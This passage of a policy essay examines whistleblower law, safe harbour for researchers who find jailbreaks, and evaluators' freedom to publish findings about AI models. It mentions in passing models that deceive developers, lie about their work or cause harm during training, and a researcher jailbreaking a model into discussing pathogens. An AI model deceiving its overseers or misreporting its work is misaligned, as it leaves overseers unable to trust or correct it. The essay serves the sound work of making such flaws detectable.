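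The law protects covered employees who report a danger before anyone is hurt. They need only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, and don't have to prove their prediction. Critics have overstated the narrowing in this respect. San Francisco Public Press lists reports made before any harm occurs as unprotected, and a privacy advocate it quotes said a whistleblower would need a crystal ball. The larger obstacle is how much harm the danger must threaten. An employee who foresees an accident that would kill 40 people has no clear protection unless the company has also broken a law.

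The table compares SB 53 with other protections. New York's comes from its general whistleblower law, which its AI law leaves in place.

| | Who is protected | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California, violations | All employees | Suspected breaches of the law, including SB 53 |
| California, dangers | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk |
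| New York | Employees and contractors | Breaches of the law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety |
| European Union | Employees, contractors and others, including relatives | Breaches of EU law in the areas it covers, including the AI Act |
| Proposed federal act | AI employees, and contractors in the June 2026 version | Violations, and substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security |

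The EU's whistleblower directive protects relatives from retaliation, which would matter in the San Francisco Bay Area, where spouses often both work in AI. It also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act on a report. But it covers only breaches of the law, and there may be no breach when a model deceives its developer without doing harm.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues, who support the bill, consider a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face intrusion and warned the government. Current federal law might not have protected her, and SB 53 might not have either, because the danger could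 have fallen short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The proposed act would require only that she reasonably believed there was a substantial and specific danger. The act would also stop employers from using arbitration clauses signed in advance to keep such disputes out of court.

Even without a law, companies could publish their whistleblowing policies so that outsiders and job applicants could check whether staff may approach a regulator. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that of the seven developers it graded, only OpenAI had published its full policy, and that OpenAI did so after the press exposed the terms it set for departing employees. SB 53 has since required large developers to set up an internal reporting channel, but not to publish their whistleblowing policies.

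Whistleblower protection mainly raises the chance of detection. In the earlier illustration, 20 employees who each had a 1% chance of talking created an 18% chance of exposure in a year. If protection raised each person's chance to 3%, the total would be about 46%, well above the one-in-three level at which disclosure became the cheaper choice. If the law protected only five of the 20, the total would be about 26%, still below that level. A company could also respond by telling fewer people, which would make the flaw harder for its engineers to fix.

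### Safe harbour for outside researchers

Outside researchers can find jailbreaks and other faults in released products, but they can't see a training run. They also risk reprisal from developers. If a biologist gets a model to discuss pathogens, the developer could sue her for breaking its terms, which may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection. It could also close her account, which would end her research. In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre therefore asked developers for a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical one against suspensions.

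In 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposed safe harbour alongside standard flaw reports and disclosure programmes. Its 34 authors included people from Google, Microsoft and the bounty platform HackerOne. According to Longpre and Appel, they wanted developers to publish rules for testers and take legal action only if there was evidence that a tester had broken them. They also proposed a coordination centre much like the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave later called for.

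Developers have granted only part of the protection that Longpre's group requested. Anthropic has promised not to sue bounty participants and runs an open programme for cyber jailbreaks, but neither measure clearly extends that protection to the biologist's work on pathogens.

Software researchers also worry about lawsuits. *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (Simpson, 2026) cites a US government survey in which 60% of researchers gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor. Yet 92% said they had used some form of coordinated disclosure, so the threat doesn't silence most of them. It may push them to publish without the vendor. In May 2026, a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse published unpatched Windows vulnerabilities with working exploit code, saying that private reporting to Microsoft had failed. Microsoft accused the researcher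 of enabling crime and invoked its Digital Crimes Unit. After other researchers protested, the company said it had no intention of pursuing people for conducting or publishing security research.

Safe harbour reduces the risk researchers take when they report flaws. It also makes a developer's flaws more likely to become public, because more people will look for them and fewer will fear the consequences of talking about them. Like the aviation waiver, it needs limits. A promise that covers testing and private reporting needn't cover publishing working instructions for a weapon or stealing other users' data to demonstrate a flaw.

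### Can evaluators publish without consent?

Evaluators are outside organisations that developers allow to test models before release, so they can catch deception or dangerous abilities before the public can find them. But developers grant this access voluntarily, and "you have to stay on their good side", Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluator METR, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some testers said they now get days with a model instead of weeks, often through a single connection shared with other testers, which limits how much they can run. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may get less time with the next model or no access at all.

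Evaluators seldom publish their contracts, so it isn't known how many need a developer's consent to publish their findings. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR said it had worked under an NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. It said its other published reports hadn't needed this approval. Irregular warned its clients privately about the 2026 intrusions and declined to give journalists details. The UK AI Security Institute published its own account of the incident in its tests. It also relies on developers for early access, but as a government body it doesn't depend on them for income.

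SB 53 does not protect evaluators from retaliation for reporting a danger or assisting a government investigation. A ban on retaliation would be hard to enforce because a developer can decline to renew a contract without giving a reason. A legal duty to report may protect evaluators better. If every evaluator must report the same findings, a developer gains less by switching to a more discreet one.

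Anthropic has proposed such a duty in a draft federal bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and tell it about certain imminent risks within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Developers could pay evaluators as long as payment didn't depend on the results. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates objected that other parts of the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

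The proposed duty is narrow, because it would apply only to imminent risks as large as those in SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. An evaluator that caught a model lying about its work would probably still need any permission its contract requires before telling anyone. It would also have to test the model early enough. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests, before the usual pre-release checks. Evaluators with access at that stage could see some flaws that otherwise only employees know about.
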